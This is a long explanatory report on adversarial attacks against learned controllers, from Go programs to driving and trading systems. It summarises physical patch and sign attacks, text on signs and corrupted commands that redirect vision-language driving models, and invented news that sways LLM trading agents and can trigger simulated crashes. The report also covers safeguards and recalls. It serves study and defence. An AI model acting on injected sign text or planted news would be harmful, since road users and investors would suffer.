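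Attackers who must act through ordinary moves are more restricted on a road than in Go. Gleave points out that other drivers can influence what a car's camera sees, but they cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. Much of the research on altered images therefore assumes more power than another driver has. A sequence of ordinary manoeuvres might still make a driving policy fail, as the contorted robot made its opponent fall without touching it.

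The risk of injury and prison also deters people from causing crashes. Few people throw bricks from bridges at human drivers, though it is an easy way to harm them, so there is good reason to expect attacks on cars to be rare. In the formula above, deterrence lowers $q$ but leaves $s$ unchanged. Deterrence is also likely to be weaker when the attack looks like normal driving and the victim's software appears to be at fault. In trading, it has to overcome a stronger motive because the attacker can earn money directly.

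Gleave and colleagues separate security-critical uses, where someone may want to attack the system, from safety-critical ones, where failures can do serious harm. In 2023 they considered it unwise to use AI in any security-critical setting and urged serious caution in safety-critical ones. Trading is usually security-critical. Driving is always safety-critical but may only occasionally attract an attacker.

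Updating a system can defeat an attack on it, but not reliably. Wang and colleagues found that an attack on KataGo's latest network also worked well against a network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but not against a much earlier one. A carmaker therefore cannot assume that its next update will remove a flaw nobody has identified. A trading firm can change its program more often, and an attacker may not know when it has changed.

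### What safeguards could change

A deployed controller does not work alone, which is the best reason to doubt the comparison with KataGo. A car may have several kinds of sensor and a separate system that brakes for obstacles. A trading firm can set a hard limit on its losses, and a person can shut the program down. Such measures can turn a network's mistake into a sudden stop or a small loss. KataGo had nothing comparable, so the win rates from its games do not apply to a whole car or firm.

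The Go experiments give some evidence about which safeguards would help. Extra sensors can correct a false reading, but KataGo's input was correct for every stone, and it still evaluated the position wrongly. Several accurate sensors would not fix that kind of error if they all fed the same policy.

A second check can also share the first one's errors. KataGo's search relied on the same network that had misjudged the position, so even very deep search did not stop the attack. A safeguard that requested help when the network's uncertainty was high would usually have acted too late, because KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed high until just before it lost its stones.

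Hard limits did better, since the hand-written rule against premature passing stopped the pass attack, though not the cyclic one. A limit can therefore reliably prevent the failures it covers and still do nothing about others. Human supervision might have helped even more in Go, since an amateur could see that the ring was in danger and save it. But a person supervising a car may have only a second or two to notice the problem and act, and an automated trading system can lose money faster than anyone can react.

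### Disagreement over how much the flaw matters

In an online discussion of the 2023 results, one commenter called the cyclic attack a curiosity of mainly academic interest, arguing that its cause was probably known and that more training would almost certainly fix it. Another found the results unsurprising. This commenter argued that neural networks come with no useful worst-case guarantee, so developers of safety-critical systems should already have assumed that they had such flaws. The same commenter doubted that one more demonstration would persuade anyone who did not already think so.

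They also disagreed about what it would mean if nobody found another flaw. The second commenter said that few people have a reason to search for weaknesses in Go programs. He or she also doubted that the first would bet at 1,000 to 1 that 50 researcher-years of searching would find nothing new. About a year later, Tseng and colleagues reported the gift attack and the newer cyclic attacks. These attacks are strong evidence against the prediction that more training would soon solve the problem, though they do not show that it never will.

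One of the Go researchers said that about half the people who warned him against the project thought he was very unlikely to find a weakness, while the other half thought weaknesses obviously existed and there was no point in demonstrating one. He had expected to find some weaknesses but did not know how hard it would be, partly because larger training sets had made image classifiers more robust. The results convinced him that robustness improves less with scale than he had thought.

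Stephen Casper, an MIT researcher outside the team, told Scientific American that the later results were some of the strongest evidence so far that it is hard to make advanced models behave robustly. Huan Zhang of the University of Illinois, also outside the team, was more cautious about what the results implied for AI in general, and thought the main lesson was how poorly people understand the systems they build.

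Much of the disagreement is about whether developers can acceptably repair flaws one at a time, as they appear. KataGo's developer can, because each flaw leads only to some lost games before it is discovered. A trading firm might accept this approach if its limits kept the first loss small. The approach is much harder to defend for a car, where the first sign of a flaw may be a death.

### One flaw in many copies

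A flaw matters more when thousands of machines share it. Human drivers have different weaknesses, so a trick that fools one may not fool the next, but cars with the same policy and sensors are likely to respond to the same situation in the same way.

Suppose each of 10,000 cars has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any given day, so that the fleet averages one failure a day. If the cars fail independently, the chance of more than ten failures in one day is about 1 in 100 million. If a single event triggers every failure, the average is still one a day, but no cars fail on most days and the whole fleet fails together about once in 27 years. An attacker who discovers the trigger can cause that failure without waiting for it to happen by chance.

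Identical copies also make it more worthwhile to look for a flaw. Let $F$ be the cost of finding an attack, $b$ the attacker's gain from each use, $c$ the cost of each use and $n$ the number of victims. The attack pays if

$$n(b-c)>F$$

If an attack costs $1 million to find and yields $500 per victim after other costs, the attacker needs more than 2,000 victims to make a profit. The attacker would not recover the search cost from a single car, but could from a fleet of 10,000. The attacker may need only one car to practise on.

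Running identical copies of a system helps the defender in one way, because a single update can repair all of them. But someone has to find the flaw first, and the repair has to cover its variations, which KataGo's extra training failed to do.

Buying from different suppliers may not remove the risk. Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and FineArt came from different teams, and all were vulnerable to the cyclic attack. Tseng and colleagues think a common cause is more likely than separate ones. Two carmakers that train similar networks on similar data could also share a flaw, though the Go results cannot show how likely this is. If several trading firms shared a flaw, the same misleading orders could make all their programs sell at once, and each sale would push the price down further for the others.

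## How learned driving systems can be made to fail

An automated vehicle usually processes information in several stages. Cameras, radar and laser scanners (lidar) measure the surroundings. Perception software turns the measurements into a list of objects, such as pedestrians, cars and signs. Prediction software estimates where other road users will go, planning software chooses a path, and control software converts the path into steering, throttle and braking. Some newer designs, called end-to-end models, replace much of this chain with one network that turns camera images into a driving decision.

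### Where an outsider can interfere

Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, so an attacker who sends extra pulses can create returns from an object that does not exist. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki et al., 2026) reviews such attacks, along with attacks that fool several types of sensor at once and attacks on the car's estimate of its own motion. The software uses that estimate to correct for how far the car travels during a laser scan, so a wrong estimate puts objects in the wrong place. These different methods can all produce similar errors in the object list: a false object, a missing one, or a real one in the wrong position.

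An attacker can target the perception stage by altering what the camera records. Stickers on a stop sign may keep the software from detecting it, which researchers call a hiding attack. A printed poster may make the software detect a sign where there is none, which they call an appearing attack. Marks on the road surface could similarly mislead lane-detection software.

Another driver can influence prediction and planning by how they drive. Someone who drifts towards a lane line may cause the software to predict that they will cut in, even though every sensor reading is correct. This is the driving equivalent of an adversarial policy, and there is much less experimental evidence about it than about altered signs. The control system is harder to attack without breaking into the car's computers, although an attacker may be able to delay the information it depends on.

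### Attacks that must work from a moving car

An attacker who alters a stored image knows exactly what the network will receive. A sign beside a road looks different in every frame, because its size, angle and lighting change as the car approaches, and a pattern that works at 20 metres may do nothing at 10. Researchers therefore optimise the pattern over many simulated views. Let $z$ be the printed pattern, $\omega$ a random change of view drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{V}$, and $J$ a loss that is low when the network gives the answer the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the pattern that minimises the *expectation over transformations*, which a computer estimates from $K$ sampled views:

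$$\mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim\mathcal{V}}\big[J(z,\omega)\big]\approx\frac{J(z,\omega_1)+\cdots+J(z,\omega_K)}{K}$$

Because this is an average, a pattern can score well and still fail at some distances. The average also doesn't measure how the pattern performs in conditions missing from $\mathcal{V}$, such as rain or darkness.

In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) used this method against three vision-language models, which are networks that take in images and produce descriptions or decisions in words. Their $\mathcal{V}$ covered only shifts of up to 5 pixels, brightness changes of up to 10%, and small changes in contrast. The researchers could query the models but not inspect them.

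The patterns were tested in two scenes in a driving simulator. In the first, a car approached a crosswalk at 30 km/h while a pedestrian crossed, and the pattern filled a one-square-metre advertising panel on a bus shelter. In the second, the car travelled at 85 km/h beside a concrete barrier, and a billboard carried a pattern meant to make the model recommend turning right, into the barrier. Across both scenes, the models recommended the attacker's action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without the pattern. Frames were taken half a second apart, and the failures lasted an average of 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames, or roughly three seconds.

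These percentages count recommendations in individual frames, not crashes. The models also relied on a single camera, whereas many automated vehicles have other sensors whose data could contradict the camera's. Fernandez and colleagues defend using a simulator by citing earlier work in which weaknesses found in simulation also appeared in physical systems. Tests on production cars have had more mixed results.

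### Traffic signs and production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. Later work also reported high success rates, but mostly against academic models. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested whether those rates held for cars that people can buy.

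The team borrowed or rented four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. They reproduced three published hiding attacks, building a version of each with each of two publicly available networks because the manufacturers' networks are secret. The targets were stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. Not every car recognised both types, which left 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public network. The team tested each combination in three drives at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure, on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign to the driver when it should have.

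Two of the 30 combinations succeeded in all three runs, and the other 28 failed every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original papers tested their attacks on unfamiliar networks. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car, which still recognised altered speed limit signs. The original rates were also a poor guide to which attack would work. The attack with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, fooled none of the cars, while one of the two versions of an attack with a reported rate of 18.9% fooled a car every time.

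One reason may be that the cars keep signs in memory. The researchers showed each stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Hiding a sign from such a car therefore has to work at every moment when the car could register it, while a fake sign only has to be registered once.

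Suppose the car has $m$ chances to register a sign, and an attack succeeds with probability $x$ at each. If the chances are independent, then

$$P(\text{sign stays hidden})=x^m,\qquad P(\text{fake sign appears})=1-(1-x)^m$$

With $x=0.5$ and $m=5$, both attacks fool the network in half of all frames, but the hiding attack succeeds 3.1% of the time and the appearing attack 96.9%. Wang, Xie and colleagues applied a version of this calculation to attacks they had measured at distances of up to 30 metres, with full access to the network. One hiding attack worked in 56.8% of frames on average but only 10% between 5 and 10 metres, and its calculated success rate against a car with memory was 6.6%. A second hiding attack worked in 87.1% of frames on average, and its calculated rate was 45.1%. An appearing attack from the same paper as the second hiding attack had a calculated rate of 87.6%.

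The independence assumption probably exaggerates the difference. A pattern that fools a network at 20 metres is more likely than usual to fool it at 19, so real hiding attacks may do better than the formula predicts and real appearing attacks worse. Speed also matters, because in the paper's model $m=d/(vt)$, where $d$ is the distance over which the car can detect the sign, $v$ is its speed and $t$ is the time it needs to register the sign. A car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres at 5 mph, but less than 3 seconds at 25 mph. The slow rooftop tests therefore gave the cars more chances to see the sign than they would have had on a street.

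Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the car that the attacks fooled had it and they never fooled the one car without it. Differences between the manufacturers' networks and the public ones may matter as much, and an attacker with access to a car's own network might do far better. The results are good evidence that published attacks do not transfer reliably, but much weaker evidence that the cars are robust, since nobody in the study optimised an attack against the cars themselves.

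### Text that changes the plan

Attackers can also exploit vision-language models, because these models can treat words in a camera image as instructions. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) searched automatically for wording on signs that would redirect such models, and tested it on a driving system, two drone systems and a real robotic vehicle. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) gives an example in which a driving model treated an advertisement as a reason to turn right. When told to drive forward, the unprotected model also kept going despite a "Road Closed" sign.

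Removing all text from the camera image would be a simple defence against the advertisement, but it would also remove the closure sign. The model has to distinguish text it should follow from text it should ignore, and it got both of these examples wrong.

Some models also receive typed or spoken commands. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) studied two versions of Alpamayo, an NVIDIA driving model that writes out short reasoning as well as a path for the car. They left the camera images unchanged and corrupted only the text command, by changing capital letters, scrambling words or adding wrong characters. A person could still understand the command.

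In one test, on 195 recorded driving samples, they tried several corruptions of each command and counted a success if any of them worked. The corruptions changed the object, risk or planned action named in the older version's reasoning in 76% to 89% of cases, depending on which part they examined. They then ran 50 clips in a closed-loop simulator, using one random corruption each time they called the model, without searching for one that worked. The attack on the path still succeeded in up to 72% of clips.

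An attack counted as successful if the car strayed further from the recorded route than it had with a clean command, by more than a set margin and for a sustained period. The 72% is therefore not a crash rate, although the corrupted commands did increase collisions and driving off the road or in the wrong lane. A roadside bystander would not normally have access to the command text, but the same errors could arise without an attacker if speech recognition garbled a passenger's request.

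The model's written reasoning was a poor warning of danger. It sometimes changed while the path stayed much the same, and sometimes hardly changed when the path changed a lot, so a supervisor who checked only the reasoning could miss a dangerous path. Simple rules that filtered the text reduced the problem substantially. They are a sensible precaution but, like KataGo's rule against premature passing, may not stop a different attack.

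### When a perception error becomes a crash

Much research on attacks tests one component at a time, as *AD²* (2026) points out, so it misses how an early error can grow in a closed loop. A car can also absorb errors before they affect its path.

Tracking can correct brief detection failures. A tracker links detections of the same object from frame to frame and keeps the object on its list, typically for up to three seconds, if it goes undetected for a few frames. A pattern that hides a pedestrian in only one frame therefore has little effect. The failures that Fernandez and colleagues produced lasted about as long as a typical tracker keeps an undetected object, so tracking might not have corrected them. Tracking also can't help with a pedestrian whom the network has never detected.

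Sensor fusion combines readings from different kinds of sensor, so the lidar can detect a pedestrian that the camera misses. But the designer has to decide what the car does when the sensors disagree. If the car brakes for anything that one sensor reports, an attacker can stop it with false laser returns. If it instead waits for two sensors to agree, an attacker only has to hide an object from one of them. Fusion also helps less with road signs, because the car usually relies on a camera to read them.

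Nascimento and colleagues measured what happens when an error gets past these protections. They simulated a car crossing an intersection without traffic lights while other cars crossed its path, and altered the object information just before it reached the planning and control software. The study compared 9,661 runs with such errors to 8,695 without. The errors multiplied the odds of a collision (the chance of a collision divided by the chance of none) by 3.09. Collisions were rare to begin with, so well over 90% of crossings with errors still ended safely. Some errors were much more dangerous than others:

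| Error in the information reaching the planner | Odds of collision, relative to no error |
|---|---|
| A car is missing | 5.20 |
| Part of the view is blank | 4.92 |
| The scene is rotated | 2.52 |
| A car appears that is not there | 2.23 |
| The information arrives late | 1.81 |
| Objects are shifted sideways or lengthwise | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

The details of an error mattered even more than its type. Rotating the scene 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by 7.23, while rotating it to the left had no significant effect. Errors about the first car in the crossing traffic multiplied the odds by 6.09, but errors about the third car reduced them to about a quarter of the baseline. The researchers attributed these differences to the layout and traffic of this one intersection, so the figures would change elsewhere. An attacker would choose the error and the moment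 that do the most harm, so the overall figure of 3.09 is a poor measure of the risk from an attack.

A delay of 20 simulation cycles had no significant effect, but a delay of 40 tripled the odds of a collision. This matters for models that reason in words, because Teymoorianfard and colleagues found that corrupted commands could make Alpamayo's reasoning much longer, which would delay its decision.

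Errors that caused no collision still reduced the margin for other mistakes. The car's closest distance to the crossing traffic fell on average from 8.62 metres to 7.02.

### Failures without an attacker

Robotaxis have also failed in ordinary traffic. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Alphabet, recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 because cars had driven past stopped school buses. The recall document, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), contains Waymo's own account of the cause. (NHTSA is the US road safety regulator.)

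Waymo's cars had long had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The trouble began when a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes treated itself as blocking the bus and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions, and said the sensors that detect pedestrians worked normally throughout. Better sensors would not have fixed this failure, because the errors were in prediction and planning.

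Waymo updated every affected car by 17 November 2025, but the repair may not have been enough. NHTSA opened an inquiry into it in November 2026 because most of the school bus incidents it had identified took place after Waymo had finished the update. The cause of the later incidents is still unknown, and could be the same fault or others that look similar.

A second recall, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covered 3,871 vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones at speed. In April 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix six times. On one day in May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo said the software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The seven similar failures in one day illustrate how a flaw in software shared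 by many cars can cause a cluster of incidents.

Waymo finished updating the cars at the end of June, but the problem returned. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report from November 2026, says that California banned Waymo from driving on freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide and issued another recall, for which it was still working on a remedy. It issued a separate recall after a collision in which a car had followed a police officer's directions and the officer was then briefly hidden from view.

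NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers another case, in which cars that detected a flooded lane on a faster road might slow down without stopping.

These documents neither confirm nor rule out a malicious attack on a deployed fleet. None attributes a failure to an attacker, but recall reports describe defects in the vehicle, and a hostile driver's manoeuvre could look like ordinary traffic in a car's records. The successful attacks described above were all researchers' experiments, most of them in simulation. The recalls do show that cones, closure signs and stopped buses were enough to cause unsafe driving when nobody was trying to cause it. Anyone can put out cones, so an attacker could use such a failure as a starting point for developing an attack.

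## How automated traders can be manipulated

Unlike someone who alters a road sign, a trader who wants to mislead a competitor's program can put exact numbers into its input. The trader does this through the *limit order book*, the list of waiting offers to buy and sell a share, which the exchange continuously updates and publishes.

A limit order gives a number of shares and the worst price the trader will accept. Suppose the book for one share contains these orders:

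| Price | Shares that buyers want | Shares that sellers offer |
|---|---|---|
| $9.02 | | 400 |
| $9.01 | | 200 |
| $9.00 | 300 | |
| $8.99 | 500 | |

No trade takes place, because the highest price any buyer will pay is a cent below the lowest price any seller will accept. If a new buyer asks for 250 shares at up to $9.02, the exchange gives them the 200 shares at $9.01 and 50 of those at $9.02, which raises the lowest selling price to $9.02. Traders can cancel any order that has not yet traded.

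The orders waiting in a market's order book give some indication of where the price will go. A long queue of sell orders, for example, suggests that it will fall. Many automated traders therefore use the order book as an input. This leaves them unusually exposed to manipulation, because anyone with access to the market can add orders to the book. Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* that honest and malicious traders all receive the same data from the exchange. An attacker's orders soon enter every competitor's input, without the attacker having to break into their systems.

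*Spoofing* means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel, to give a false impression of supply or demand. Someone who wants to buy cheaply might offer to sell 1,000 shares at $9.02. Other traders then expect the price to fall and lower their own selling prices, and the spoofer buys from them and withdraws the false offer. The United States banned the practice in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Honest traders often cancel orders too, so a single spoofing order looks just like an honest order that was cancelled. Goldblum and colleagues regard spoofing orders as crude, hand-made adversarial examples, and tested whether an optimiser could find better ones.

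### Fooling a price predictor

The researchers built their own victims from Nasdaq order books for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia, recorded in September and October 2019. They reduced each snapshot of a book to one number, the size-weighted average of the ten best buying prices and the ten best selling prices:

$$\text{SWA}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{10}\left(p_i^B s_i^B+p_i^S s_i^S\right)}{\sum_{i=1}^{10}\left(s_i^B+s_i^S\right)}$$

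Here $p_i^B$ is the $i$-th best buying price and $s_i^B$ is the number of shares buyers want at that price, while $p_i^S$ and $s_i^S$ are the same quantities for sellers. In the small book above, the average is $9.0036. The spoofer's 1,000 shares raise it to $9.0104, although nobody has traded. A person would take the new offer as a sign that the price will fall, but the average rises because sellers' prices are higher than buyers'. A network trained on this average has to learn from past data what such movements mean.

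Each input contained 6,000 values, covering 60 seconds at intervals of a hundredth of a second. The model had to predict whether the average would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. The researchers set the thresholds so that "about the same" was right a third of the time, and a random guess would be right 33.3% of the time. For each share they trained a linear model, an ordinary neural network with four hidden layers, and an LSTM, which is a network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of it. On days they had not trained on, the models were right 34.2% to 37.1% of the time. That is a small advantage, but profitable price predictors typically beat simple guessing by only a few percentage points.

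The attacker could add whole numbers of shares at any of the ten best prices on either side of the order book. An added order stayed in the book until a trade took place at its price, and the researchers then counted it as filled. They followed the gradient of the model's loss, as in attacks on images, and stopped when the prediction became wrong or the orders totaled $100,000.

The attack was measured in three ways. Its *cost* is the change in the value of the attacker's cash and shares over the minute. This averaged less than $1 before transaction fees because few of the orders traded. The *capital* is the money the attacker would need if every order traded. The *relative size* is the fraction of all the shares in the order book that come from the attacker's orders.

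| Share | Model | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Average capital | Relative size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Linear | 34.7% | 16.7% | $26,808 | 0.4% |
| Ford | Ordinary network | 36.6% | 7.2% | $24,055 | 0.4% |
| Ford | LSTM | 36.4% | 21.8% | $10,340 | under 0.1% |
| General Electric | Linear | 36.4% | 19.5% | $34,513 | 0.6% |
| General Electric | Ordinary network | 36.9% | 9.9% | $23,853 | 0.4% |
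| General Electric | LSTM | 35.7% | 20.6% | $12,580 | under 0.1% |
| Nvidia | Linear | 34.2% | 29.0% | $53,805 | 2.5% |
| Nvidia | Ordinary network | 35.7% | 27.6% | $49,556 | 2.4% |
| Nvidia | LSTM | 37.1% | 35.6% | $5,327 | under 0.1% |

For Ford, the attack overturned about 80% of the ordinary network's correct predictions. Its success depended on choosing the orders well, since random orders worth more than $2 million never lowered any model's accuracy by more than 3.5 percentage points. Nvidia was harder to attack because its shares cost about $180 each, compared with $9 for Ford, and fewer of them traded. Each added share therefore changed the average more, so the optimiser could adjust it less finely.

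This first attack was unrealistic because the attacker knew the right answer, saw the whole minute in advance and had the victim's parameters. Goldblum and colleagues therefore also computed a fixed schedule of orders that an attacker could use at any time, specifying how many shares to add at each moment and how far from the best price to place them. They optimised the schedule on past data for one model, then applied it to new data and to other models. They counted the attack as successful when it changed a correct prediction to the one the attacker wanted.

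On Ford stock data, a schedule of added orders designed to attack the ordinary network succeeded 36.1% of the time against that network, 40.5% against the LSTM and 11.9% against the linear model. The added orders made up less than 1% of the order book. Some schedules placed orders on alternate sides of the book to create a dip in the average, and the model then predicted a rebound.

The LSTM seemed the most robust model under the first attack but was the most vulnerable to the borrowed schedules. The researchers suspect that its gradients gave the first attack too little guidance. A developer who ran only that attack would have wrongly concluded that the LSTM was the safest model.

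These experiments do not show a financial loss. They used a recorded order book, so other traders could not react to the added orders. The attacked models only made predictions, whereas a real trading system also has rules for when to act on them. The models were also deliberately simple, and a firm's system may use much more than one average.

### An attacker that trades

In *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents*, Ataiefard and Hemmati (2023) attacked three automated traders trained by reinforcement learning: a basic one, one that combined three algorithms, and one from an industrial partner. They used a simulated market where every order could affect the price. As in the attack on KataGo, they trained each victim first and then trained an adversary against it. The adversary could only place orders, and its reward combined its own assets with how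 much it changed the victim's choices.

The adversary could not see the victim's code or weights, but it saw the victim's decision at each step. During training, its reward also depended on the probabilities the victim assigned to each possible action. An outsider on an anonymous exchange would normally see neither the decisions nor the probabilities, so the attack assumed more access than most competitors have.

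Over about 50 simulated days in each of three markets, the victims' cumulative returns fell by 64% to 95%. The industrial trader lost the least. Direct trades with the adversary accounted for only 10% to 18% of the losses. Most of the harm came from how the adversary's orders changed the order book data that the victims used.

The adversary also lost money, between 14% and 43% of its starting budget, and it lost most against the industrial trader. Ataiefard and Hemmati call the attack efficient because the victims' percentages are larger. But those are percentages of the victims' profit, not of a starting budget, so the adversary may have lost more dollars than it cost the victim. Such an attack would make sense only for someone who gains some other way, such as by holding a position that profits when the victim trades badly.

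### Language models that read the news

Traders built on large language models also read news and social media, so anyone who can publish a false story may be able to influence them without placing an order. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) replayed a month of US share prices to two kinds of agent and inserted invented news. The kind that chose its own tools and steps earned 7.8% without news, 11.6% with genuine news and 5.3% with invented news. It also took much larger risks when it had news of either kind, at one point holding almost 80% of its portfolio in one company's shares.

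The other agent followed a fixed sequence of steps. It earned 5.8% with the invented news and never put more than about 19% of its portfolio in one stock. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the sequence's limits, since the agent still based its decisions on the false stories. In another attack, they intercepted the first agent's requests for both prices and news. The agent bought during an invented crash and sold everything during the invented recovery. Comparing the news with the price would not have exposed the deception, because the attacker supplied both.

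Many automated trading systems divide the work among several agents, such as analysts who summarise the news, a trader who proposes a decision and a risk manager who approves it. Designers hope the honest agents will outweigh a deceived one. Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, tested this on Bitcoin and four shares, using prices and news from early 2026 that the models could not have seen in training. They replaced 10% of the news articles with invented ones. Among decisions that did not already match the attacker's aim, 19% changed to "buy" when the stories favoured buying, and 22% to "sell" when they favoured selling. Replacing 80% of the articles raised the share that changed to "buy" only to 31%. An attacker who could write into the risk manager's input succeeded more than 95% of the time, because no other agent checked the final decision.

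Na and colleagues also tried a majority vote among three analysts. If an attacker deceives one analyst, the other two can outvote it, but only when they agree. With GPT-4.1, invented news about a share produced a false "sell" in 0.7% of cases and a false "buy" in 44.2%. The rates differed because at least one honest analyst already favoured buying on 44.6% of the days in the "buy" test, so one deceived analyst could complete the majority. Deceiving two analysts raised the success rate to 68.7%.

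Overriding the risk manager changed 97% of the decisions the attacker targeted, but the median effect of a successful change on a $100,000 portfolio was zero. A decision to sell, for instance, has no effect if the portfolio holds no shares. Repeated attacks did more damage. A sustained attack with invented news cut the voting system's advantage over buying and holding from 12.3 percentage points to 0.3.

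*Contagion on the Trading Floor* (Sua, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports a narrower test, in which some designs resisted false information much better than others. The test added strongly negative posts to the social media feed of a system trading Apple shares over one month of 2021. When 15% of the posts it read were hostile, the system's return fell by 0.6 percentage points. At 30%, its return fell by 3.2 points, and that of a single agent doing all the work fell by 5.6. Two designs limited the fall to 1.3 points or less even when 75% of the posts were hostile. One had separate agents argue for and against the share, and the other had several agents compare overlapping sets of reports.

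The attacker in this study followed a fixed script and did not adapt to the designs that resisted it. As with KataGo's defences, these small losses are therefore a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do.

### One headline and hundreds of agents

A false story may do more harm when many similar agents read it at once. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, reviewed 15 published designs for language-model traders. None described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model, and one popular design took more than four minutes to decide. None of the seven designs with released code enforced a loss or position limit outside the model.

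Three recent models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, were given a holding of 300 shares and a list of recent prices. Half the tests included an unsourced headline saying that regulators were investigating the company's accounts. Luna sold in 77% of these tests and the other two sold in all of them, and nearly every sale covered the whole holding. All three also sold everything after reading a fake press release that had cut Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000.

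Knowledge of past hoaxes gave little protection when the wording changed slightly. In 2013, someone hacked the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of an attack on the White House that named Barack Obama. Gemini sold in only 28% of cases after reading this report, and most of its other replies mentioned the hack or called the report a hoax. When the researchers changed "Barack Obama" to "the President", Gemini sold in 96% of cases.

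To find out what such decisions would do together, Wang and Saxena built a simulated market for a share whose true value is always $100. The price moves with the balance of buying and selling, plus some noise. *Value traders* buy 80 shares a second for every dollar by which the price $p$ is below $100. If everyone else sells at a steady rate of $r$ shares a second, the price stops falling when the value traders buy equally fast:

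$$80\,(100-p)=r,\qquad\text{so}\qquad 100-p=\frac{r}{80}$$

Selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, lowers the price by about $2.50. In the simulation, 400 agents together own 120,000 shares, and each makes a decision once every four minutes. If a headline leads them all to sell, they do so within four minutes, at 500 shares a second, which is enough to lower the price by about $6.25. The simulated price fell further, to an average low of about $90.40, because the orders were bunched together and the market became thinner as the price swung more widely.

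Wang and Saxena counted any fall of 5% or more as a crash. The headline caused a crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents and in 92% with 200. With 300 or more agents, every run crashed for all three models they used. An attacker who had bet on a falling price could profit without hacking anything.

The researchers then added controls that did not depend on the language model. Hard limits capped each agent's position and stopped it from trading once it had lost 3%. With 400 agents, these limits reduced the average fall after the headline to 3.6%, but 6% of runs still crashed because agents sold before they had lost anything. A separate rule froze new orders for ten minutes after any sharp fall, which reduced the average fall to 1.1%. With both controls, no run crashed. The trading pause used by US exchanges did not start in any of 300 runs with the headline. Requiring a second source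 for the story also prevented the crash, but another outlet might repeat a real hoax.

The crash depended on agents acting at nearly the same time. When each agent decided at its own interval of one to ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in 13% of runs, but 600 did so in 97%. Crashing a market five times as deep took about 1,500 agents. That is roughly 1% of the agent-run accounts the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, but all 1,500 would have to trade the same share and decide as the simulated agents did.

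The simulation cannot show how a trading firm's systems would behave. The designs came from academic papers, and the released code produces decisions but sends no orders to a broker. High-frequency firms act in less than a ten-thousandth of a second, so a model that needs four minutes does not represent their software well. Their positions and internal limits are also secret, and regulations already require brokers to check orders against set limits. In one respect the simulation may understate the danger, because its value traders always know the true price and never leave the market. The results show one way a crash could happen, but not how likely it is. They are more relevant to similar agents run by private investors than to firms.

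### When trades change the data

Some simulated crashes happened without a false headline. In one test, an ordinary sale lowered the price by 2.6%. DeepSeek agents whose holdings had lost value began to sell, which lowered the price further and led other agents to sell. With 300 agents, this ended in a crash in 94% of runs. This feedback, in which traders' reactions to prices change later prices, is called *reflexivity*.

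A simplified calculation shows how quickly this can grow. Suppose every fall of one dollar makes traders sell enough to lower the price by another $g$ dollars. An initial fall $F$ then becomes

$$F+gF+g^2F+\cdots=\frac{F}{1-g}\qquad\text{for } 0\le g<1$$

If $g$ is 0.5, the fall doubles. If $g$ is 1 or more, it continues until something else stops it. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened a crash from 9.2% to 17.3%, which corresponds to a $g$ of about 0.47.

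Stop-loss orders, which sell automatically after a set loss, are meant to protect individual traders but can make this feedback worse for everyone. When the agents used them, 400 of 450 price shocks ended with the share losing more than half its value. Each round of sales pushed other agents past their own loss limits. Limits that made agents stop trading instead of selling avoided this cascade.

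Reflexivity, in which trades move the prices that traders respond to, also makes a trading system harder to certify than a program that only predicts prices. The model $M$ in the certificate has to include other traders, whose programs are secret and may change at any time. If $M$ treats prices as fixed in advance, 400 agents could each have a valid certificate and still cause a crash together.

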